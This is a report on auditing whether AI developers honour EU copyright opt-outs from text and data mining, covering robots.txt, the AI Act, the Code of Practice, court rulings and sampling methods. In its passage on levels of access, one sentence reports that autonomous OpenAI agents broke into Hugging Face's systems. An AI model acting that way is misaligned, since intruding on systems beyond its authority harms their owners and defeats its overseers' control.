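# Auditing whether AI systems honor legally required opt-outs

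## What the law requires and what an auditor can see

An opt-out audit checks whether an AI developer respects people's legal right to refuse certain uses of their works or data. In the European Union, authors and publishers can refuse to let others analyse their works with software, a right that covers at least much of AI training. Some privacy laws give individuals a comparable say over their personal data. Authors and publishers usually declare their refusal through a publicly readable signal on a website, but often only the developer knows what it then collects, discards and trains on. An audit tries to determine whether the developer used the works despite the signal, and how well it can do so depends a good deal on who carries it out.

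Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, ran into this difficulty when it sued Google in Budapest. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the company claimed that Google had trained the language models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles, and that Gemini had reproduced those articles in answers to users between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser whose opinion does not bind the judges, gave his view on 3 November 2026 in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He found that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on the articles, and partly for that reason he advised the court to leave the training questions aside, but he accepted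 that the chatbot had "presumably" used the articles in its answers. The judges have yet to rule.

*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the single exchange that the company gave as its illustration. In July 2023 one of the company's sites reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. An unknown user later asked Gemini to summarise the site's article about the plan. The summary mentioned a pool 25 metres by 15 and critics who feared for the environment, neither of which was in the article. The user's request had named the site, the singer and the dolphins, so a model that had never processed the article could probably have produced much the same text. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, called the Hungarian court's reference "factually murky". A newspaper that had reserved all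 its articles in advance and wanted to know whether a developer had used them would start from evidence of about this quality unless it could look beyond the chatbot's answers.

### The opt-out and the duty to respect it

Copying a protected work normally requires permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which means any automated technique for analysing digital text or data to generate information, such as patterns or correlations. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for that purpose, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, unless the rightholder has opted out. Under Article 4(3), rightholders opt out by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by "machine-readable means in the case of content made publicly available online". A developer then needs a licence or some other legal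 ground to copy the work.

What counts as "machine-readable" is disputed. Recital 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means, although most such terms are ordinary prose. Under the same recital, rightholders "should be able to apply measures to ensure that their reservations" are respected, so the legislators foresaw publishers monitoring crawlers on their own sites.

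The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, places a second duty on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and power chatbots. Article 53(1)(c), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a provider to "put in place a policy to comply with Union law on copyright", and in particular to "identify and comply with" reservations under Article 4(3), "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025). Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from this one. A provider can rely on a voluntary Code of Practice to show that it complies.

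These two provisions call for different audits. A rightholder who relies on Article 4(3) wants to know whether somebody copied a particular work after a valid reservation. Article 53(1)(c) concerns a policy, so a regulator will ask whether the provider's procedures find reservations and act on them across millions of sites. A provider that overlooks the reservation on one page may infringe copyright, but that doesn't prove its policy is bad. A provider with no policy breaches Article 53(1)(c) even if nobody can name a work it copied. It remains open to argument how much the Act demands beyond a written policy.

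Under the European Commission's *Recital 106*, any provider that places a model on the EU market should honor opt-outs, wherever the training took place. Wolters Kluwer's legal blog post *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* argues that recitals only explain a law's purpose and cannot create duties. Until a court settles the point, an auditor who finds an opted-out page in a corpus assembled outside Europe cannot be certain that EU law forbade the copying. US copyright law has no equivalent statutory opt-out, and courts decide case by case whether training is fair use, as Kochetkov explains in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026).

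### Five points at which evidence can exist

A reserved article reaches an AI system's output in up to five steps. The publisher posts a signal, a crawler fetches the page, someone keeps a copy in a training corpus (the collection of material from which a model learns), a developer trains a model on that corpus, and a chatbot gives an answer. Live retrieval, in which a system looks up web pages when a user asks a question, skips the corpus and training steps. Gemini, for instance, can do this.

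**The signal.** A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Site operators address crawlers mainly through robots.txt, a file at the root of a website, by listing which pages a named crawler may fetch. The name is the user agent, a short text that a crawler or browser sends with each request. A newspaper's file might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
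```

In the first two lines, the site owner asks GPTBot, a crawler that OpenAI runs to collect training data, to stay away from the whole site. The asterisk stands for every crawler without its own entry, and the last line is a request for those crawlers to avoid only the subscribers' section. Magdalena Serafin, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the file as guidance to compliant bots. A bot that ignores it can still copy the page.

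Most opt-outs are made through robots.txt, though sites can also use tags inside a page or labels attached to a single image. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3,445,751 reachable sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains in October 2026. In each domain, robots.txt was the main mechanism for more than 93% of opt-outs.

Anyone can read a site's current robots.txt, but site operators change these files, so the current version is poor evidence of the rules in place when a crawler visited two years ago. For that, the auditor needs an archived copy or the site operator's own records. Robots.txt also does not cover copies of a work on other sites, such as a newspaper's photograph that another website republishes.

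A web server normally logs the time of each request, the page requested, and the visitor's network address and user agent. The site's operator and its hosting company can read this log, but outsiders cannot. The log is the best evidence a publisher has, but the user agent can be false. A developer's crawler can identify itself as an ordinary browser, and a stranger's program can identify itself as GPTBot.

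A developer can also get the newspaper's articles without visiting its site, which leaves no trace of the developer. Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes copies of a large part of the web, is the main source of web data for training AI models, and it collects pages with its own crawler, CCBot. The sample file above lets CCBot copy every article outside the subscribers' section, and a developer can then take those articles from Common Crawl. This gap is common. Lawenda found that, among sites that opted out by naming crawlers, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged from only 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland across five countries. Before counting anything, an auditor has to settle the legal question of whether a line addressed to GPTBot alone reserves rights against everybody else.

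Anyone with enough storage can search a public dataset for a work or a whole web domain. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) cites research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large public dataset for models that combine images and text. This shows that the collectors kept the items, but not which companies trained on them or how many of the notices were valid opt-outs under EU law. A bare copyright notice does not clearly reserve rights against text and data mining.

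Most commercial corpora are private. Kochetkov points out that rightholders cannot independently inspect them, so their only routine source is the summary of training content that the AI Act requires providers to publish. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) calls it impossible, because of this opacity, to know whether developers meet the conditions of the exception. That is about right for a rightholder facing a private corpus, but too strong as a general statement, because a regulator who obtains the corpus can inspect it.

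**The training.** A copy in a company's storage may not have reached a model, because developers filter what they collect. The direct evidence is the developer's record of which files went into which training run. Outsiders have only statistical tests, known as membership inference, which estimate from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) lists several such methods under development. The Advocate General thought Like Company's case on training failed at this step.

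A chatbot's answers are the easiest evidence to collect, because anyone can question a public chatbot and save the reply. But an accurate summary of a story may come from training, live retrieval, another site that repeated the story, or the wording of the question. Live retrieval should leave an entry in the publisher's log at about the time of the question, unless the chatbot used a stored copy, so an auditor who controls both the question and the website can distinguish between some of these explanations. In the dolphin exchange, neither the user nor the exact date was known, so nobody could compare the exchange with the log.

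### Two ways to be wrong

A system that handles opt-outs can fail in two ways. A *missed opt-out* occurs when the system uses material that a rightholder had validly reserved. A *wrongful exclusion* occurs when the system blocks or drops material that was lawful to use, such as a page that nobody reserved, or mere facts and data, which copyright does not protect.

An audit needs a separate rate for each error. The rate of missed opt-outs is the number of reserved items the system used, divided by all validly reserved items. The rate of wrongful exclusions is the number of lawful items it dropped, divided by all items that were lawful to use. A single accuracy figure would be misleading because opt-outs are rare on the ordinary web. Of the sites that Lawenda reached, 45,837, or about 1.3%, published an opt-out signal. If all those signals were valid and no other site had reserved anything,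 a developer that ignored them all would treat 98.7% of sites correctly. The rate of missed opt-outs is also insufficient alone, because a developer that discarded the entire crawl would have a rate of zero.

The two errors do not have the same legal weight. Article 4 permits mining but does not require it, so leaving out a newspaper that has not opted out infringes no copyright. An auditor should still count these exclusions, because a developer can lower its rate of missed opt-outs by excluding sites that never opted out, and some site owners want AI systems to find their sites.

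An auditor may need information that is not on the website to sort a case into one category or the other. A developer that used a reserved article may have had a licence from the publisher, in which case it made no error. A university may have copied the article for scientific research, which is covered by a separate exception in Article 3 of the directive that Article 4 does not affect. It can also be unclear who made the refusal. IdoSell, a Polish e-commerce platform, disallows AI crawlers in a shop's robots.txt unless the merchant sets a switch to "yes". If the merchant has never seen the switch, a developer that skips the shop has either honoured an opt-out or excluded material that nobody chose to reserve, depending on whether the platform's default counts as the merchant's decision.

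### Three levels of access

Writers on AI audits usually grade an auditor's access to a model from "black-box" (inputs and outputs only) to "white-box" (the model's internal workings). In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much such access helped in three simulated audits. Deeper access helped less than more queries and computing power in estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, but it was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another.

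None of the three tasks concerned opt-outs, and the scale suits them poorly. A model's internal numbers don't include a list of its sources, so an auditor with complete white-box access might still be unable to tell whether a certain article was in the corpus. Records such as logs, datasets and the crawler's settings on a given day matter more here. Goyal and colleagues mention documentation and logs as other kinds of access their method could include. So for opt-outs, it makes more sense to grade auditors by the records they can reach. An outsider, such as a researcher or journalist, has only what is public. A rightholder who runs a website also has its server logs. A regulator can ask for the developer's internal records.

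| Question | Outsider | Rightholder with server logs | Regulator with internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the site carry an opt-out on a given day? | Today, yes; earlier, only from archives | Yes, from its own records | Yes, if the developer saved the signal when it crawled |
| Did the developer's crawler fetch a reserved page? | Only on test sites that the outsider runs | Yes, if the visitor is identifiable | Yes, including crawlers under other names |
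| Is the page in the training corpus? | Only if the corpus is public | Only if the corpus is public | Yes |
| Did the developer train a model on it? | Statistical indications at best | Statistical indications at best | Yes, if the training records are complete |
| Did the developer have a licence? | Rarely | Yes, for its own works | Yes |
| Did the developer drop lawful material? | Only from a public corpus, and then partly | Can see that crawlers stayed away, seldom why | Yes, by comparing the data before and after filtering |

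An outsider can get some of what the second column lists by setting up websites and reading their logs. The outsider then controls the opt-out signal and can see which pages crawlers fetch, but the pages are artificial and a developer's crawler may never visit them. A publisher can study real traffic, but only to its own sites, and a crawler that honors opt-outs on a newspaper's site may not do so on a small blog.

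The regulator's column looks the strongest, and no other column can replace it for the third and fourth questions. In the EU, the regulator is the European Commission, acting through its AI Office. Providers must give the office technical documentation covering the training process if it asks. The Act keeps this material confidential, so the regulator may know the answer to a newspaper's question but be unable to share it. Researchers invited by a company have less access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation was limited to seven questions set in advance, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

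Internal records also come from the company under audit, which may have kept them badly or selectively. Publishers' server logs cover less, but the developer did not write them. A regulator can check the developer's crawl records against log entries from a sample of publishers. If a publisher's log shows a fetch from one of the developer's network addresses and the crawl records omit it, those records are incomplete, and the regulator should give less weight to what they contain about every other site.

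## Deciding which opt-outs count

Even with a complete crawl record, an auditor cannot count missed opt-outs until someone decides which refusals are valid. Suppose a newspaper's terms page forbids AI training but its robots.txt doesn't mention AI, and a training crawler copies a thousand articles. From the same log, an auditor who accepts terms pages will count a thousand missed opt-outs, while one who accepts only robots.txt will count none. Auditors have to write down the test of validity before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever test gives the more striking number.

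An auditor needs to specify who may declare an opt-out, in what form, against which uses and by what date. Opt-outs can be classified by form using the three tiers in Lawenda's survey of national domains. Tier 1 is a protocol designed for text and data mining. Tier 2 covers other signals that software can act on, such as a robots.txt group that names a generative AI crawler and closes the whole site to it. Tier 3 covers refusals written only in ordinary prose, such as a comment inside robots.txt, with no machine-readable signal alongside. Rules that close a site to all crawlers do not count, because they mention no AI use. Lawenda was studying what sites declare, and a court could take a narrower or wider view of which opt-outs are valid. Reporting results by tier lets readers exclude the opt-outs they consider invalid.

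### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

The copyright chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice is the EU's closest thing to an official test of which opt-outs count. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Anyone auditing a company that has not signed the copyright chapter has to argue directly from the directive and the AI Act.

The first of the chapter's five measures, Measure 1.1, requires signatories to write a copyright policy in a single document, keep it current and make named parts of the company responsible for it. Under Measure 1.2, their crawlers may not get around paywalls or other effective technical barriers, and must skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. A copy made by getting around a paywall falls outside the Article 4 exception whether or not the publisher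 opted out, so the auditor doesn't need to check for an opt-out in that case.

Under Measure 1.4, signatories build safeguards against models reproducing training content in infringing outputs, and forbid infringing uses in their terms. Measure 1.5 requires them to name a contact for rightholders and handle complaints within a reasonable time. A regulator could ask for those complaints, which amount to a ready-made list of alleged missed opt-outs.

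Under the opt-out commitments in Measure 1.3, signatories promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as specified in RFC 9309, a 2022 document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. The specification covers most of the unclear cases. A crawler with a group of rules under its own name follows only that group. So a site that closes its subscribers' section to everyone, and later adds a GPTBot group that covers only its photographs, has accidentally opened the subscribers' section to GPTBot. Where an "allow" rule and a "disallow" rule both match a page, the longer rule applies. If the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch anything, but if the server returns an internal error, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. Crawlers should not normally rely on a saved copy of the file for more than a day, so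 a fetch three hours after a change is not a violation, but one three weeks later is.

A signatory to the Code must keep its training crawler out of a site that disallows all crawlers, even if the owner only wanted to save bandwidth. It is harder to say whether such a rule also expressly reserves rights under Article 4(3), and Lawenda's refusal to count it is defensible. It therefore makes sense to record breaches of the Code separately from missed opt-outs.

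Measure 1.3 also commits signatories to follow other machine-readable protocols, but only if an international or European standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are state of the art, widely used by rightholders and generally agreed in a process run at EU level. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and let rightholders receive automatic notice of changes. The measure covers crawling for text and data mining and training, so a crawler that only builds a search index is not clearly covered. The Code leaves copyright law to apply as before to datasets crawled by third parties, so a signatory whose own crawler fully complies could still infringe by using files from Common Crawl.

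### Formats in use

Robots.txt rules name crawlers but don't specify how they may use a page, so a publisher who wants to refuse training has to know the name of every training crawler. Lawenda found that among sites that opted out through crawler rules, the share that named only one operator's crawlers ranged from 20% in Poland to 42% in Slovakia.

Google offers an opt-out under the name `Google-Extended`, which does not belong to any crawler. According to Rijo's *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026), a site that blocks `Google-Extended` in robots.txt refuses the use of its pages for training Gemini models and for "grounding", Google's word for live retrieval, in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, its developer platform. The opt-out does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI answers in Google Search. Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the pages either way, so a publisher cannot tell from its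 logs whether Google honors the opt-out.

Other formats state purposes instead of names. The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, is the one built most directly for Article 4(3). A site can use it to reserve text and data mining in a small file at a fixed address, in a header that the server sends with each page, or in a tag within the page. Legally, it is about as clear as a signal can be. But hardly anyone uses it, and it was the main mechanism for at most 1.73% of opt-outs in any of Lawenda's five domains. It came from a World Wide Web Consortium community group and has not been adopted by a standards body, so a signatory could argue that Measure 1.3 does not yet require it to check for TDMRep.

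Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, launched Content Signals in September 2025. A site adds a line such as `Content-Signal: ai-train=no` to robots.txt, with separate categories for training, feeding pages to an AI system as input, and search. In December 2025, a group backed mainly by American online publishers released Really Simple Licensing, which uses robots.txt to point to a separate licence file. Its broadest category covers any automated processing, and the second part of Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* likens this category to the EU's notion of text and data mining.

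The IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, to agree on one vocabulary for all such statements. By December 2025 its draft defined only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and according to the same post, whose author helps edit the draft, neither was close to consensus. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic sent the group a much simpler proposal. A site adds an ordinary robots.txt group addressed to `__usage_ai-training` and lists under it whatever it closes to training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said the same day that they would follow it. Sasson notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026) that none of the three was doing so yet, and that an asterisk group can never match the new name, so no older robots.txt file contains the signal by accident. OpenAI aims to follow the proposal in "the coming months" and is keeping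 its existing crawler controls, according to its post *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.

Companies will not all interpret the opt-out signal the same way. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google will apply it to grounding in Gemini as well as training. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes it as covering only training, which matches the signal's name but not Google's announced practice. An auditor who used one definition for every company would either accuse some of them unfairly or fail to hold Google to its promise.

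### Signals tied to an address and signals tied to a work

The formats described so far normally attach to a location on the web. This works well for a newspaper that writes and hosts its own articles, but badly for a photographer whose picture appears on forty sites owned by other people, because the photographer cannot edit those sites' robots.txt files. If thirty-nine of the sites refuse training and one does not, a developer can copy the picture from that one site and still have followed every opt-out signal it encountered.

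One remedy is to record the opt-out in the file's metadata. The press-standards body IPTC has built PLUS, an image-licensing scheme, into its photo metadata, and PLUS includes a field for whether data mining is allowed. C2PA, a standard for signed records of a file's origin, can record a similar statement. The opt-out then stays with the image unless a website strips the metadata on upload or someone takes a screenshot. Text has no equally common container for metadata, and a paragraph copied from an article carries none.

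Registries of works leave the file unchanged. The rightholder enters the work in a list, and developers check their collections against the list before training. Spawning, a company founded by artists and engineers, built one called the Do Not Train registry. Unlike a website signal, a registry can cover copies collected years ago. But it needs a way to recognise cropped or recompressed copies, and a way to stop people from registering works that are not theirs. False registrations would wrongly exclude works from training.

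An auditor using address-based signals counts fetches and checks what the site displayed at the time of each one. If the signals are work-based, the auditor counts copies in the corpus, and where they came from may not matter. The two methods can give opposite results for a photograph whose owner has opted out but which was collected from a site that allows crawling, so the auditor has to specify in the written test which type of signal governs, or report both results.

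An audit also has to state who may opt out on behalf of a work. The Hamburg Regional Court dealt with this in *Kneschke v LAION*, where a stock photo agency had opted out and the photographer brought the claim. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the court held that a licensee can validly opt out and that the photographer could rely on it, because only the agency could place a signal on the site hosting the picture. That rule is sensible for licensees, but it doesn't settle how an auditor should treat a hosting company that opts out for customers who never asked.

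### Whether the Commission has settled the list

In 2025 and 2026 the European Commission consulted on which protocols besides robots.txt were "generally agreed" for the purposes of Measure 1.3. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We ?*, by the picture agency association CEPIC, reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement. By October 2026 the Commission had published no list. Until it does, a signatory can argue that only robots.txt is generally agreed, and an auditor has little basis for disputing this in the case of a protocol that no standards organisation has adopted.

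Rightholders object that robots.txt, the one format everybody accepts, was not made for them. Site owners control the file, but as Lawenda notes, they are often not the rightholders of what they publish. This is a particular problem for photographers, illustrators and composers. Blocking a crawler through robots.txt can also lose a publisher readers if the same crawler feeds both an AI product and a search engine. The Code only encourages signatories with search engines to prevent such harm. A reader commenting on the Wolters Kluwer post argues that terms and conditions should count as opt-outs, because most online content was published long before opt-outs were known and carries no machine-readable signal.

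Developers and dataset makers answer that they cannot obey opt-outs they cannot reliably find. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes large datasets of image links and captions, argued in court that a restriction is machine-readable only if software can locate, understand and correctly classify it without risk of misinterpretation, and that this requires a shared vocabulary. That is a stricter standard than anyone applies to the filters developers already run on their data. Still, each extra format creates more ways for two signals on one page to contradict each other, and somebody then has to decide which prevails.

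### Refusals in ordinary prose

Robert Kneschke's lawsuit over a photograph raised the question of whether an opt-out written in ordinary language counts. LAION had downloaded the photograph from an agency's site in 2021 to check that it matched its caption, although the agency's terms forbade automated access. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim under the exception for scientific research, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. In passing, it leaned towards accepting the agency's terms as machine-readable, reasoning that modern AI software can understand ordinary language.

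Hamburg's appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 but disagreed with the lower court about the terms. It could have decided the case on the research exception alone, as the law firm Freshfields observes, but it also held the opt-out invalid. Wolters Kluwer says this is the first time an EU court has substantively addressed what "machine-readable" means for AI. The judges held that software must be able to act on the reservation automatically, and they judged this by what software could do in 2021, when LAION made its copy.

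The two courts reached different outcomes, but both made the validity of an opt-out depend on what software can do. One considered the AI of 2024 and the other that of 2021, and neither ruled that an opt-out written in prose can never count. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a further appeal on 3 September 2026. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich case about song lyrics, the judges accepted that the exception can cover training but, as Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* notes, said almost nothing about how to opt out of it.

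The best argument for accepting opt-outs written in prose is that Recital 18 mentions terms and conditions. A developer that sells software for reading contracts would also struggle to claim that it cannot read a terms page. But terms pages come in dozens of languages, have no standard address, and often combine a ban on scraping with exceptions that a lawyer would have to interpret. Software that errs on the side of caution will exclude sites whose owners never opted out.

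Lawenda's scan of terms pages flagged 59 as containing an opt-out, and blind labelling confirmed 54 of them, or 92%. That is respectable for a simple scan, but it doesn't measure how many opt-outs the scan missed. Including terms pages seems to make only a modest difference to the number of sites that opt out. In Germany, it would add about 5%, and at most about 12%, to the opt-outs that Lawenda counted. The difference may be larger by value, if stock agencies and big publishers rely on their terms more than ordinary sites do.

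### Rulings on crawler names and indexing

A robots.txt line addressed to GPTBot may not bind other crawlers. In *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, decided in October 2024, several publishers sued a media-monitoring company that scraped their news sites. Their robots.txt files blocked certain AI crawlers by name but did not mention HowardsHome's. The Amsterdam District Court held that the files were therefore not a valid reservation of rights against HowardsHome.

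The Amsterdam ruling fits the way robots.txt works, but it lets a sixth company copy everything from a publisher that has blocked five AI crawlers by name, even though that publisher has shown fairly plainly that it objects to AI training. An auditor who follows the ruling will count opt-outs separately for each developer. An auditor who reads the named blocks as a general refusal will count more opt-outs and should expect the count to be disputed.

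The other half of the test is which uses an opt-out covers. According to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, the Budapest Court of Appeal treated large-scale scraping and indexing of websites as text and data mining under Article 4. If that is right, a reservation against text and data mining can bind crawlers that build search indexes as well as those that gather training data. Many publishers who write "no text and data mining" probably do not intend to be removed from search results.

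### The Advocate General on training and on live retrieval

In *Like Company v Google*, Advocate General Szpunar treated the two uses quite differently. Besides the missing evidence, he had a legal reason to set the training questions aside. The press publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which training is not, and Like Company did not claim copyright in the articles. He answered the questions anyway, for completeness, but warned that some of his views on these points were provisional.

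Szpunar thinks Article 4 generally permits training, as long as the developer avoids pirate libraries and respects opt-outs. According to Cornelißen's account of the opinion, he describes robots.txt as a usual way to opt out and expressly mentions Google-Extended. He thinks a reservation in a site's terms could also suffice if current crawlers reliably understand it. He refers rightholders who want to check compliance to the published summary of training data, but it describes sources in general terms and would rarely show whether a particular article was used.

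The condition about crawlers turns a legal dispute into something an auditor can measure. The auditor could collect a few hundred terms pages, have lawyers mark which contain a reservation, run the software available to developers at the time on the same pages, and report how often it agreed with the lawyers. The opinion leaves open what rate of agreement would count as reliable.

The opt-out matters less for live retrieval. The opinion treats fetching an article to answer a user as an online use, so the press publishers' right applies, but that right covers only the article's form of expression, not its facts. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises two ways to infringe. One is to access the article unlawfully, in particular by circumventing effective technical measures such as a paywall. The other is to reuse the article's expression in an answer so recognisably that the reader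 no longer needs the original. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible measures against them. Rijo reports that Szpunar doubted that the dolphin summary met this test.

A robots.txt rule does not block access the way a paywall does, so it is hard to see how a crawler that ignores the rule has circumvented an "effective technical measure". If the Court follows the opinion, a refusal in robots.txt may carry considerable weight against training but little against a chatbot that paraphrases the page.

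Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open has implicitly agreed to their use in chatbots. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, quotes the reason: blocking the relevant bots "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". Schrepel objects that this undermines the opinion's later claim that publishers are in a strong bargaining position, since a publisher that blocks the chatbot may lose its search traffic while the chatbot simply uses another newspaper. An auditor can therefore treat a site without an opt-out signal as open to lawful mining for training, but the missing signal does not prove that the publisher agreed to live retrieval.

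Until the judges rule, a test built on the opinion is a forecast of the law.

### Why the date matters

Kneschke's agency had its terms in place in January 2021, five months before Germany's general mining exception took effect. LAION argued that a clause written before the law could not be a reservation under it. The Regional Court disagreed, holding that an opt-out need not refer to any particular version of the law. On appeal, the date counted against the photographer because the judges assessed the clause by the software available in 2021. The same clause might be valid against a copy made in 2026.

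Whether an opt-out counts can also depend on its date. OpenAI made the name GPTBot public in August 2023, so no publisher could have refused it by name before then, and a blank robots.txt file from 2022 is no evidence of the owner's wishes. Microsoft has let sites opt out through the older page tags NoArchive and NoCache, but will stop reading them that way on 1 March 2027. That change applies only to Microsoft's own systems and does not determine what Article 4(3) accepts, so a page that still carries either tag in April 2027 will need a legal judgement that it did not need in February.

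Copies made before an opt-out are the hardest to classify. Suppose a developer crawled a site in 2022, the publisher opted out in 2024, and the developer trains a new model on the stored pages in 2026. The developer can point out that it made the copy lawfully and that Article 4 lets it keep copies for as long as mining requires. The publisher can reply that each training run makes fresh copies, and that its opt-out applies to those made in 2026. Measure 1.3 somewhat supports the developer, since its transparency commitment refers to reservations at the time of crawling, but a voluntary code cannot determine what the directive permits. The auditor should log the dates of the crawl and of each training run, and publish a separate count of opt-outs for each date.

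### One site, two tests

A hypothetical regional newspaper's robots.txt file bars GPTBot from the whole site and all other crawlers from only the subscribers' section. An archive saved the file on 3 March 2026, and it did not change for the rest of the month. The newspaper's terms page, dated 1 February 2025, includes the sentence "Nobody may use our articles for text and data mining or to train artificial intelligence." The server log for 12 March 2026 shows that GPTBot, CCBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User visited one freely readable article. Like GPTBot, the last two belong to OpenAI. OAI-SearchBot indexes pages for search, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question calls for it.

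Under the strict test, an opt-out counts only if a machine-readable signal addresses the visiting crawler or the purpose of its visit. Under the broad test, an express refusal in prose also counts if software at the time could reliably find and understand it. The table assumes that software in March 2026 could.

| Visitor | Strict test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (training) | Reserved, by name | Reserved |
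| CCBot (dataset for others to train on) | Not reserved; the asterisk group closes only the subscribers' section | Reserved, through the terms page |
| OAI-SearchBot (search) | Not reserved, for the same reason | Reserved if indexing is text and data mining, as the Budapest court held |
| ChatGPT-User (live retrieval) | Not reserved | Doubtful; fetching one page for one reader may not be mining at all |

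If each visitor fetched 100 such articles, the auditor would report 100 missed opt-outs under the strict test and 200 or 300 under the broad one, depending on how the indexing question is answered. The chatbot's 100 fetches are better left out of both totals. Under Szpunar's approach, their lawfulness depends on how the chatbot reached the page and how closely its answer followed the text, so they need a separate test.

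The entries in the table depend on when the visits took place. In March 2023, the terms page did not yet contain its sentence and GPTBot had no public name, so no cell would read "reserved". If the newspaper adds a `__usage_ai-training` group on 1 November 2026 and CCBot returns a week later, an auditor could call the pages reserved even under the strict test, because the group specifies a purpose in a form any program can parse. However, Common Crawl is not among the companies that have announced support, and the proposal would be nine days old at the time of the visit. I expect the two sides to disagree about that row more than any other, and a careful auditor would flag those fetches separately.

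## Drawing the sample and counting errors

One newspaper's opt-outs can't show how a developer treats the rest of the web, so an auditor has to draw a sample from a list of sites or works, known as the sampling frame. Depending on the frame they used, researchers have found opt-outs on anywhere from under 1% to 60% of sites.

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 websites of software and finance companies from startup investor Y Combinator's public directory. Of the 569 that gave a usable response, 3.2% blocked at least one AI training crawler, which is unsurprising for young companies that want people to find them. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) took its list from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets. Of the highly rated outlets with a robots.txt file, 60.0% closed the whole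 site to at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. An auditor who tested a crawler only on highly rated news sites would learn only how it treats the owners most likely to complain.

### How restrictions spread

Opt-outs aimed at AI are recent, and the biggest sites adopted them first. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) sampled domains from three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains that contributed the most text to each corpus, plus 10,000 chosen at random from the domains that appear in all three. They collected monthly copies of each site's robots.txt for January 2016 to April 2024 from the Wayback Machine, a web archive.

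In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these corpora came from sites that barred the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive from all their pages. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20% to 33% in a year, and the increase began right after OpenAI and Google published the names GPTBot and Google-Extended. News sites led the change. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025.

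Longpre and colleagues also found restrictive robots.txt files on 26.5% of the top 2,000 domains but only 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. These are shares of domains, while the 5% to 7% above is a share of text, so an auditor has to say whether a rate is by site or by volume. A developer that honors the opt-outs of every small blog but ignores that of one large newspaper has a low rate of missed opt-outs by site but possibly a high one by volume.

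### Five national webs and one registry

For each of the five national domains, Lawenda took every domain that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026 and visited all of them in October. For Poland he added domains from earlier crawls and domains found through links. Of the 3.4 million sites that answered, the share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, with 2.08% in Poland and 2.94% in Slovakia. He used a popularity ranking only for comparison, and found that ranked sites opted out 3.6 to 13.0 times as often as unranked ones, depending on the country.

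Because Lawenda visited every site on the lists, these rates have no sampling error. They can still be wrong about the national web, since the lists hold only 13.4% of registered German domains and 31.0% of Polish ones, the highest share of the five countries. The missing domains might differ from the listed ones. Lawenda could check this in Slovakia because its registry, unlike the other four, publishes the names of all its registered domains, 493,505 in total. He drew 10,000 of them at random, and 7,787 responded.

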